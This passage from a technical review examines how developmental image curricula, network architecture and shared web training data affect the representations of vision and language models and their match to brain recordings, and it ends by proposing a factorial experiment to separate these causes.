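Here $S_t$ is colour sensitivity at age $t$, so a value of 0.3 gives an image that is 70% grey. For contrast, they split the image into waves of different frequencies and deleted those weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

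$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity from 0 to 1, $t$ is age in months, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $\lambda$ is 100. If sensitivity is 0 at birth, the network receives only waves with at least 1/10,000 of the strongest wave's power. At 200 months, with a sensitivity of 0.9, the limit is 1/200,000 of that power.

In the cue-conflict test of shape against texture, contrast had by far the largest effect on a ResNet-50:

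| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| Blur only | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
| Contrast only | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Each row after the first comes from a single network, but the differences are large. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest waves in a photograph carry the overall structure of objects, while the weaker ones mostly carry texture. If so, removing the weaker waves early in training would force the network to use shape.

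On ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, a mild version of the method raised shape bias from 34% to 70% and accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. A stronger version reached 83% shape bias but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The method also helped on a different test, in which objects in a scene are arranged to form a hidden shape. The strongest version found the shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on style-transferred photographs. The gain in shape bias is therefore less likely to have come only from quirks of the cue-conflict images.

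Degrading images changes both what a network sees and when it sees it. To separate these effects, Lu and colleagues trained a network on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. Shape bias was clearly lower than with the natural order, so the order contributed. But only training in the natural order ends with clear images like those in the test.

The experiments of Cai and colleagues partly deal with this problem. They trained networks on frames from child S's video, without labels. Images went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp during the first 30% of training, after which the networks trained on normal images. A shuffled version used the same degraded images in random order at the start, so it also ended with normal images. These are the accuracies on objects from the child's video and on ImageNet photographs:

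| Training method and network | Child's video: natural order | Child's video: shuffled | Child's video: standard training | ImageNet: natural order | ImageNet: standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 54.5% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 63.7% | 63.2% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 63.0% | 56.3% | 54.9% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| DINO, transformer | 55.1% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| DINO, ResNet | 59.9% | 43.5% | 52.6% | 75.9% | 74.9% |

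On the child's video, training in the natural order scored 3 to 16 points higher than training on the same images in shuffled order, which is good evidence that order matters. The comparison with standard training is harder to interpret, because the new method also encouraged the network to represent neighbouring frames similarly. On ImageNet photographs, the new method had no consistent advantage over standard training.

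Shape bias was higher with the natural order than with the shuffled one in all four cases, but it never exceeded 45%. One possible reason is that Cai and colleagues did not vary contrast, which had the largest effect in Lu and colleagues' experiments. They also used only three categories and a slightly different formula in their shape test, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

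Both studies changed the quality of the images over time but not their subject matter, which also changes for real infants. *EgoBabyVLM* cites earlier head-camera recordings showing that infants see fewer faces and more hands as they grow. Researchers could test the effect of this order by training one network on a child's recordings in the order they were made and another on the same recordings in random order.

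## When does architecture matter more than data?

Researchers can estimate how much architecture contributes, separately from data, by giving a network random weights and measuring how closely its representations match those of a brain or another network. These tests suggest that architecture matters most in early layers, after little training, and for properties that the wiring fixes regardless of the data. The results are easy to misread, because some similarity measures give random networks high scores even when the networks have little in common.

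### Random networks as models of the brain

A convolutional network has built-in structure even when its weights are random. Each unit responds only to a small neighbourhood, the same filters apply everywhere in the image, and each layer builds on the one before. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes these features as hard-coded knowledge about the spatial structure of natural images, which helps a network learn from small datasets.

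Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, tested how well networks with random weights match the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a high-level region involved in recognising objects. Using brain scans of 15 adults looking at 92 images, they compared which pairs of images each network and each brain represented as similar. A variant of AlexNet with random weights matched IT better than the standard AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Training improved the standard AlexNet's match but worsened the variant's, whether or not the training used labels.

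Besides convolution, the variant had a hand-designed filter that picked out edges before the first layer, and it rescaled its activations differently. Truzzi and Cusack doubt that the edge filter explains the result, because an earlier study found that edge detection alone matched the brain much less well than AlexNet did. But the experiment compared too few architectures to show which difference mattered.

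In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks, according to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. They greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer, then fitted linear maps from these features to recordings from macaques and to human brain scans. The extra features helped some architectures more than others, and the convolutional networks aligned surprisingly well with the brain. Since none of the networks had been trained, the difference between them must come from their architecture.

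Training may not improve a network's predictions of neural activity in mice. *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition* reports that a network with random weights predicted the activity of thousands of neurons in four visual areas as well as a trained one did.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that, with random weights, match the brain better than trained classifiers do. These networks learned nothing from photographs, but the search selected them for their match to brain data, so in effect it fitted the architectures, rather than the weights, to data.

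The choice of random weights also affects how well an untrained network predicts brain responses. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* cites earlier findings that untrained language models predict these responses fairly well, though less well than trained ones. But when the researchers drew every weight from a normal distribution, prediction fell to about zero. Developers choose starting weights that make training efficient, and that choice can account for some of an "untrained" network's score.

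### What training adds in different brain areas

One might expect architecture to matter most in the primary visual cortex (V1), which responds mainly to simple local features. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared a small untrained convolutional network with the same network after training on 8,000 small photographs. For three people viewing 720 images, the untrained network's similarity to V1 was 0.053 and the trained network's was 0.022. However, brightness alone, a single number for each image, scored 0.054.

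Leutenegger has since found that the random network's advantage is not robust. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traces the advantage to some voxels responding more strongly than others to every image. Suppose three voxels have average responses of 10, 20 and 30. One image changes these to 11, 18 and 31, and another to 9, 22 and 29. The two patterns have a correlation of 0.94, even though the images had exactly opposite effects. Subtracting the averages first gives a correlation of −1.

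If the averages stay in, the comparison depends heavily on how strongly each image activates V1 overall, which the random network's similarities reflected more than the trained network's did. In scans of eight other people, the random network scored 0.116 higher than the trained network with the averages left in, but 0.012 lower after normalisation within each scanning session. Fitting a linear map to each voxel avoids the problem, and with this method the trained network scored higher in all eight people.

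A simple map of brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than even the trained network did, with a correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the random one. The random network's success in predicting V1 may therefore show only that convolution preserves brightness and contrast, as any reasonable model of early vision would.

These experiments don't refute Truzzi and Cusack's result, which concerned different networks and a different brain region. But that result came from the same general kind of analysis, so it needs a similar check. Kazemian and colleagues fitted linear maps, which avoid this particular problem.

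Training has clearer benefits beyond V1. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* reports that learned weights fitted recordings from V2, the next visual area, better than random ones. *Brain hierarchy score* compared trained and untrained versions of 29 networks. The untrained versions generally matched the order of the brain's visual areas less well, and their later layers had much less in common with the higher areas. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) found that every trained network it tested, including language networks, predicted brain activity recorded by electrodes better than the same network with random weights, with an average gain in correlation of 0.107.

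### More than 600 models under controlled conditions

Comparing trained with untrained networks leaves out intermediate amounts of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 models from several architecture families on ImageNet and EcoSet, using anywhere from one image per category to the full dataset. They then measured how well each model predicted recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and how closely its object recognition errors resembled those of primates.

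ResNets and EfficientNets, both convolutional, matched the brain fairly well before any training. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more data to catch up. ConvNeXts are convolutional too, so convolution alone does not guarantee a good match before training. Gokce and Schrimpf used different training recipes for the two groups, which may explain part of the gap after training but not the gap before it.

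With enough training, the families converged on similar scores. The best-fitting curve for the match to brain recordings was

$$S=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. Raising $C$ from a thousand to a million increases the predicted score from 0.30 to 0.42. Another thousandfold increase adds only 0.04, and no amount of computation takes the score above 0.48. The match to behaviour showed no such limit. Higher brain areas gained more from scale than V1 and V2 did, which fits the evidence that architecture does more of the work in early vision.

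The amount of data mattered more than the size of the model, consistent with the small effect of model size that Raugel and colleagues found with DINOv3. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that ten times as much computation is best used to process about five times as many images with a model twice as large. Models trained on photographs of places fell below the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet, so the kind of data still mattered.

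The training objective partly determined how much data an architecture needed. A small vision transformer took many more steps to reach a given score when trained on labels than when trained with DINO or SimCLR, which don't use labels. The objective had little effect on how quickly a ResNet-50 improved.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the analysis to eight datasets, including human brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. Scores levelled off in every type of recording. With little training data, CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback connections, scored well and vision transformers lagged. The gap narrowed with more data, and vision transformers could eventually overtake CORnet-S. Most of the evidence comes from the earlier collection of models, so the paper extends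 the finding to new brain data more than it tests new networks.

The plateau may reflect too little brain data as well as a limit of the networks. In the follow-up, training a small vision transformer further on brain recordings raised its average score only from 0.529 to 0.535. Using more recordings to fit the linear map had a larger effect, and for four datasets the fitted curves had no ceiling below a perfect score. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues also found, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, that nine different architectures predicted IT well after training and fitting, but fitting can hide differences between networks.

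### Are random language models really alike?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models resembled each other more before training than after it. They gave 800 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average CKA between two models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. They conclude that the models start out similar because of their architecture and that training makes them less similar. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar pattern in vision networks, where those trained to name different features resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other.

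However, CKA can be high even between unrelated networks. Suppose a layer of $p$ neurons and a layer of $q$ neurons respond to $n$ inputs with independent random noise. Each input is then similar to itself and to nothing else in both networks, which CKA counts as agreement. Its value is approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p)(1+n/q)}}$$

Pure noise scores about 0.79 with 800 inputs and 3,000 neurons per layer, a typical width for models of this size, so the 0.864 between random models is much less impressive than it looks.

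Comparing nearest neighbours is a better test. Usama and Chang found that two random models shared 59.2% of each question's five nearest neighbours, compared with 43.5% for trained models. The overlap between random models is far above chance, which would be 0.6%, or 2.5% if the models only sorted the questions into the four subjects.

One likely source of the agreement between random transformers is the wording of the questions. A random transformer gives each token a random vector and then roughly averages the vectors of the tokens it attends to. Unrelated random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so if two questions have 20 different tokens each and share 10 of them, their averages will have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 in any such network. Questions that share words would therefore have similar representations in every random transformer, even though none has learned what the words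 mean.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* found that 20 untrained ResNet-18s shared some dimensions, which consistently arise when natural images pass through layers of random filters. Because the networks were untrained, this shared structure comes from the architecture and the test images, not from training data.

Training may not make models less similar at every depth. Usama and Chang also divided each trained model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA between trained models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The earlier layers were about as similar as the random models, so the lower overall average may come mostly from the later layers. The study covers only transformers, and its 91 pairs are not independent because they come from 14 models.

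### An encoder among decoders

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared models with different architectures. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B are causal decoders, in which each token can use information only from earlier tokens. FLAN-T5 has a bidirectional encoder, in which each token can also use later ones. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between decoders but at most 0.11 between a decoder and the encoder. Mutual kNN did not separate the two kinds of pair, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 between decoders and from 0.10 to 0.40 between a decoder and the encoder.

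Cárdenas Piepereit also compared random versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the only pair for which this was possible. The two studies' results for random and trained models are strikingly different:

| Comparison | Measure | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models, 800 questions | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| 14 models, 800 questions | Shared neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, pairs of words | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
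| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, pairs of words | Mutual kNN | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the high CKA between random models is probably an artifact of the measure. The test used only 24 pairs of words, and with 48 inputs and 800 neurons in each layer, pure noise would score about 0.94. The random models also shared few neighbours. Unlike the questions, the words in each pair were chosen to look different, so random networks had little overlap in wording to pick up.

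Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the very low CKA after training to a few huge activations, which dominate CKA but have less effect on the ranking of neighbours. These activations could also explain why the encoder differed from the decoders only when measured by CKA. The experiment included one encoder and three decoders, which is too few to show that encoders in general represent words differently. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective and data, so even a clear gap would not isolate the effect of architecture.

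Some differences in representation follow directly from the architecture, so no experiment is needed to establish them. In "the bank of the river", an encoder's representation of "bank" can depend on "river", but a causal decoder's cannot, because "river" comes later. No training text changes this, although the decoder can combine the two words once it reaches "river". Similarly, a BagNet that processes only patches 9 pixels wide cannot represent how distant parts of an object fit together, however many photographs it is trained on.

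When an architecture allows several solutions, the training objective can matter more than either architecture or data. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with human similarity judgements and found that changing the objective moved a ResNet-50's score by up to 13 points. That is about twice what vision transformers gained from training on a much larger version of ImageNet, and far more than the difference among convolutional architectures trained with the same objective.

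## Do large models resemble each other because they share web data?

Large models often arrange the same inputs in similar ways, even when their architectures and objectives differ. Possible causes include learning about the same world and training on the same web data. These are hard to separate because almost everything on the web is about the world.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

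Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on one shared representation. They call this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of people in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In their account, images and texts are like the shadows because each is a partial record of the same underlying events, and a network that learned enough from either would end up with a statistical model of those events.

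Part of their evidence comes from the 78 vision models described earlier. They scored each model on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, grouped the models by score, and measured mutual kNN within each group on photographs of places. The models with the highest scores were also the most alike. But the models also differ in training data, so two strong models might resemble each other because they were trained on similar photographs.

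Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then checked whether each picture and its caption had the same nearest neighbours in the models' representations. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, though the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. CLIP models matched the language models best, presumably because they had learned from captions, and training CLIP further on ImageNet labels reduced the match. Vision and language models also matched more closely when the captions were more detailed.

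Their explanation rests partly on an idealised learner that represents two observations $x_i$ and $x_j$ according to how often they occur together:

$$\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle\approx\log\frac{P(x_i,x_j)}{P(x_i)\,P(x_j)}+c$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, a measure of similarity, and $c$ is a constant. This is the same ratio that produces linear analogies in word embeddings. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, the ratio for two images equals the ratio for their captions, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same geometry. Huh and colleagues also argue that general-purpose models have less room to differ because fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few.

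"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that real images and captions do not correspond one to one. A caption cannot convey everything about a solar eclipse, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw.

Another weak point is $P$, which describes how often things occur together in the training data, not necessarily in the world. Suppose that 10% of the images and captions online feature a beach, 10% a sunset and 4% both. The ratio is $0.04/(0.1\times0.1)=4$. If beaches and sunsets coincide in real life only as often as chance predicts, the true ratio is 1. A vision model and a language model would both learn that beaches and sunsets go together, and they would agree because of what people choose to post.

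### Three ways to share data

The rival explanation is that models resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages. Li and colleagues point out that GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web, as well as on Wikipedia and books. The training data of vision and language models can overlap too, since a web page about puffins, for example, usually has both text and pictures. Many language models were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test captions.

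Several researchers favour this explanation, at least in part. Koepke and colleagues describe broad agreement between image and text models as "expected from overlapping internet data". Usama and Chang attribute the similarity that remains between trained language models to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. Cárdenas Piepereit thinks shared training-data statistics fit most of the tested models better than an architecture-independent abstraction does, but leaves the question open. None of them tested this by training models on different data, so these are interpretations of the similarity.

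Two models can share data in at least three senses:

- **Shared examples:** both models read the same encyclopedia article about puffins.
- **Shared distribution:** the models read different articles, drawn at random from the same encyclopedia.
- **Shared world:** one model reads the encyclopedia and the other watches footage from a camera on a puffin colony.

Models that share training examples normally also share a data distribution, and their data describes the same world, so any of the three could explain their similarity. To isolate the effect of shared examples, researchers have to train models on non-overlapping examples from the same distribution. Isolating the effect of a shared distribution requires data that differs in distribution but describes the same things.

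For capable models trained on separate data about the same world, the platonic hypothesis predicts that they will still resemble each other, while the shared-data explanation predicts that most of the resemblance will disappear.

### Comparisons that keep the photographs

Many studies of convergence vary everything except the data. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared 19 networks with different architectures, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. They broke each layer's activations into principal components, the independent directions of variation, and tested how well the other networks' activations predicted each one.

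Most of the 149,743 dimensions were specific to one network, but a small number could be predicted from nearly all the other networks. These shared, or "universal", dimensions were also the most similar to human brain responses. Reducing each network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions did not worsen its overall match to the brain. In a related set of networks trained on different tasks, the most universal dimensions of a late layer grouped pictures into people, animals, food and sports.

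All 19 networks were trained on ImageNet, so the result is good evidence that very different architectures learn some of the same structure from the same photographs. It can't show whether that structure is general to the visual world or specific to ImageNet. Chen and Bonner acknowledge that the networks had a "shared visual diet". In a preliminary analysis of networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places, they still found some strongly shared dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like.

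Huh and colleagues recount a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi showed that a network trained on ImageNet could be stitched to one trained on Places and still perform well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. The networks had learned different tasks, since ImageNet's labels name objects and those of Places name scenes, and had trained on mostly different images.

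This is better evidence that networks resemble each other because they represent the same world than similarity among ImageNet networks is, but the two datasets still have much in common. Both consist largely of photographs that people took and put online, usually with the subject upright, well lit and near the middle. A kitchen in Places contains many of the objects that ImageNet labels separately. Stitching can also succeed when two networks' geometries differ, as it did on CIFAR-10.

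Larger changes to the training images, such as using only faces or only satellite photographs, had larger effects in the studies of universality and brain prediction described earlier.

### Varying the overlap directly

The most direct test of the effect of shared examples is the experiment by Li and colleagues mentioned in the first section. They varied the proportion of identical examples in two training sets from 0 to 1, while keeping the architecture and the amount of data the same. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers, autoencoders (which compress an image and then reconstruct it) and small GPT-style language models. Li and colleagues trained ten pairs with different random seeds for images and six for text.

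CKA rose steadily with overlap for all the models except a few autoencoders. It rose whether or not the test data resembled the training data. Since everything else stayed the same, shared examples make networks more similar.

Even with zero overlap, the two networks' training data came from the same distribution. Two classifiers with no photograph in common still learned the same categories, with equal numbers of images in each. One might train on half of a dataset's cats and the other on the remaining half, so both would learn what cats look like in that dataset. Two language models with no passage in common still trained on random blocks of the same collection, such as the works of Shakespeare. The experiment therefore measures how much identical examples add to the networks' similarity when the distribution is already shared, not how similar the networks would be if the distribution were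 different.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to that question. They varied how many image categories or text collections two models had in common. At zero overlap, for example, one classifier might be trained on cats and lorries and the other on frogs and ships, or one language model on children's stories and the other on computer code. Li and colleagues call this a change of task, but in this report's terms it is mainly a change of distribution. Similarity again tended to rise with overlap, except that classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet became less similar on familiar kinds of images as they shared more categories.

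These comparisons differ in what they hold fixed:

| Comparison | Training examples | Training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Bonner, 19 architectures | Same | Same |
| Lenc and Vedaldi, ImageNet and Places | Mostly different | Different photograph collections |
| Li and colleagues, individual examples | 0% to 100% shared | Same |
| Li and colleagues, categories or text collections | 0% to 100% shared | Partly or wholly different |

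Li and colleagues also used the images of coloured shapes and digits described in the first section to vary the labels alone. To compare all three experiments, they calculated the mutual information between the amount of overlap, $A$, and the CKA score, $S$:

$$I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A)$$

$H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the score, and $H(S\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the overlap is known. The mutual information was 0.360 when only the examples varied, 0.566 when only the labels varied, and 0.747 when the categories or text collections varied along with the examples.

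These figures do not show that labels matter more than data. Mutual information measures how predictable the score is, not how much it changes. If overlap raised CKA from 0.90 to 0.92 with almost no random variation, the mutual information could be higher than if overlap raised CKA from 0.2 to 0.9 with a lot of variation. The number of overlap levels also limits how high the mutual information can be. The figure for labels comes from only one architecture and one set of very simple images.

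Shared examples probably matter less for large models than for these small ones. Suppose two things appear together in 1% of examples. A random sample of 1,000 examples will contain about 10 of these cases, give or take 3, so two separate samples could easily differ by half. A sample of a million will contain about 10,000, give or take 100. Models trained on two separate crawls of the web would therefore learn almost the same common patterns, even if the crawls shared no pages. Removing duplicate pages from one company's training data would do little to make its model differ from another's. The particular pages could still matter for rare facts.

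### How much similarity is there to explain?

Random noise can produce a high CKA score when networks have many neurons, as the comparison of untrained language models showed. Larger models usually have more neurons, so this effect alone can make them seem more alike. They also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs to compare.

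Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems. They shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, found the best match between layers again, and repeated this many times. They took a high percentile of these scores as a threshold $\tau$ and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

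If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is $0.15/0.75=0.20$. Anything below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual kNN stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the evidence that the whole geometry converges largely disappears, but that better models do increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours. They call this second, weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

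Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove a real trend. Chance CKA is highest in layers whose activations spread over many dimensions, and these need not be the layers that match best. If the chance score of such a layer grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the real score. They measured the rank correlation between model size and similarity to vision models in four families of language models:

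| Family | CKA before calibration | CKA after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, calibration did not reverse the trend in any model family. They consider global convergence an open question. The results are also fragile in other ways. Two of the families had only three model sizes, and in BLOOMZ, normalising the activations differently reversed the trends in both CKA and mutual kNN.

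Agreement about neighbours also falls as the number of candidates grows. In the test by Koepke and colleagues described in the first section, mutual kNN between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million for $k = 10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for $k = 1$. With millions of candidates, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car can be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a car of the same make in the language model, so the neighbours differ even though both are reasonable.

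Agreement between two vision models or two language models held up much better in the same test, at 0.35 to 0.62. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when $k$ was kept at 1% of the items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap. Recent language models matched vision models less well than expected from the original trend, given their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests.

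Shi and colleagues agree that mutual kNN falls as items are added, but they attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. In their own tests, mutual kNN scaled roughly as $n^{b}$, where $n$ is the number of items and chance alone would give $b = -1$. The exponent was −0.57 for pairs of vision and language models, −0.21 for pairs of vision models, and −0.01 for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed.

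Two models with identical geometry would agree at every scale, so it matters that the vision and language models agreed less at finer scales. The Pythia models kept almost all of their agreement as the scale became finer. But they shared their architecture and objective as well as their data, so the difference can't be attributed to data alone.

If vision and language models share mostly coarse distinctions, their similarity is little evidence for one explanation over the other. Almost any large source of data on dogs and cars, from the web or elsewhere, would teach a model to separate them. A better test would compare finer details, especially those the web misrepresents. If models trained on the web all placed beaches unusually close to sunsets, while models trained on other sources did not, shared data would be the obvious cause.

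### Can anything other than the web explain the agreement?

Some newer results suggest that models share more than neighbour lists reveal. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared the directions between concepts instead of their positions. Two maps of a city may put the station and the museum at different places on the page but still agree on the direction from one to the other. For concepts $i$ and $j$, with vectors $a$ in one model and $b$ in the other, the measure is

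$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j)$$

They tested 44 models after standardising each model's activations and fitting one rotation per pair on separate data:

| Pair of models | Direction between concepts | Position of each concept |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| One of each | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Randomly initialised networks had close to zero agreement on directions from one input to another, so architecture alone does not produce the agreement between trained models. But the trained models had learned mostly from web data, and the comparison does not control for that. Each concept's position is also an average over many examples, which removes much of the detail on which Koepke and colleagues found disagreement.

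*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings (2025)* provides a second line of evidence. It describes vec2vec, which converts one text encoder's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both. The method learns to map both sets of vectors into a common space and has to line them up by their overall structure. For one pair of encoders, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the correct ones, and the closest of about 8,000 candidates was the right text 99% of the time. A baseline method reached 0.70 but almost never found the right text.

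To produce this result, the two encoders must share fine structure as well as coarse categories, because knowing that a text is about birds does not pick it out from thousands of others. But both encoders process text, and text encoders typically learn from large web collections. The method was also trained and tested on texts from a single dataset. The result shows that the shared geometry is detailed, at least within text, but not where it came from. Koepke and colleagues note that unpaired matching between vision and language has worked only in restricted settings, such as datasets with 100 categories.

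The models of separate languages described earlier offer a somewhat better test, because their training data had no sentences in common. A rotation could still match most translations. But the data was still related, since people write about many of the same subjects in every language.

The clearest case of models resembling each other outside ordinary web data comes from chemistry and biology. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models (2025)* compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas written as strings, some the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others protein sequences. Their representations were significantly aligned across input types, architectures and training tasks.

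A model that learns from atomic positions is not trained on web text, so convergence does not require web text. This weakens the strongest form of the shared-data explanation but does not rule out shared data in general, because researchers in these fields rely on a few large public databases, and many of the models may have trained on the same ones. Some models in the comparison also took natural language as input. "Significantly aligned" means more similar than chance predicts, which is a much weaker claim than having the same representation.

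Knowing why large models converge would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, its causes alone do not determine whether it means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Similarity scores have the same limitation. Two models that respond alike to pictures of dogs might both represent dogs, or both represent the way people photograph dogs for the internet. Landau and Keren argue that researchers need to study how the rest of a network uses a representation and how the representation contributes to success or failure on a task.

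### An experiment that could decide between them

A factorial experiment would vary data, architecture and scale independently. It needs two data sources that show the same kinds of things, selected in different ways. These could be captioned web photographs and continuous recordings from head-mounted cameras, which capture whatever is in front of the wearer. A third source would be a simulated world with different objects and different rules about which of them appear together.

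Researchers would divide source A at random into two halves, A1 and A2, and take samples of the same size from B and C. They would train convolutional networks and transformers on each sample, with the same objective and number of updates, several random seeds and several scales. Then they would compare these pairs:

| Training data of the two models | What the models share |
|---|---|
| A1 and A1 | Examples, distribution and world |
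| A1 and A2 | Distribution and world |
| A1 and B | World |
| A1 and C | None of these |

The difference in similarity between the first two rows is the effect of shared examples. The difference between the second and third is the effect of a shared distribution, and the difference between the third and fourth is the effect of a shared world. Making every comparison both within and between architectures would show whether these effects depend on the architecture.

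The platonic hypothesis is about how models change as they grow, so the trend with scale matters more than any single score. Suppose that small models score 0.50 for similarity when their training data come from the same distribution, and 0.30 when the data come from different distributions but describe the same world. If larger models score 0.70 and 0.65, the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.05, as the hypothesis predicts. If they score 0.70 and 0.35, the gap has grown to 0.35, and most of the apparent convergence comes from the shared distribution.

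The same idea works for images and text. Researchers would train one vision model and one language model on each of two sources, then compare all four combinations:

$$D=\tfrac12\left(S_{AA}+S_{BB}-S_{AB}-S_{BA}\right)$$

$S_{AB}$ is the similarity between the vision model trained on A and the language model trained on B. If the matching pairs score 0.16 and 0.14 and the mismatched pairs both score 0.11, then $D$, the mean matching score minus the mean mismatched score, is 0.04. A source that produces better models raises the scores of a matching pair and a mismatched pair equally, so it does not affect $D$. If A and B are random halves of the same set of websites, $D$ measures the effect of shared pages. If they are different kinds of source, $D$ also includes the effect of a shared distribution.

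The test items would have to be equally unfamiliar to every model. Otherwise a model trained on the simulated world might differ from the others only because it had learned nothing useful about photographs. Researchers would also need to report both mutual kNN at several scales and calibrated CKA at fixed layers, because these measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

The hardest part is finding enough data for source B. Head-camera collections contain thousands of hours of video, but it is very repetitive, so the web sample would have to shrink to match. That would restrict the experiment to fairly small models, where the platonic hypothesis predicts the least convergence. A simulator could supply unlimited data for both sources, with one virtual camera moving at random and another taking only the kinds of pictures people like to share.
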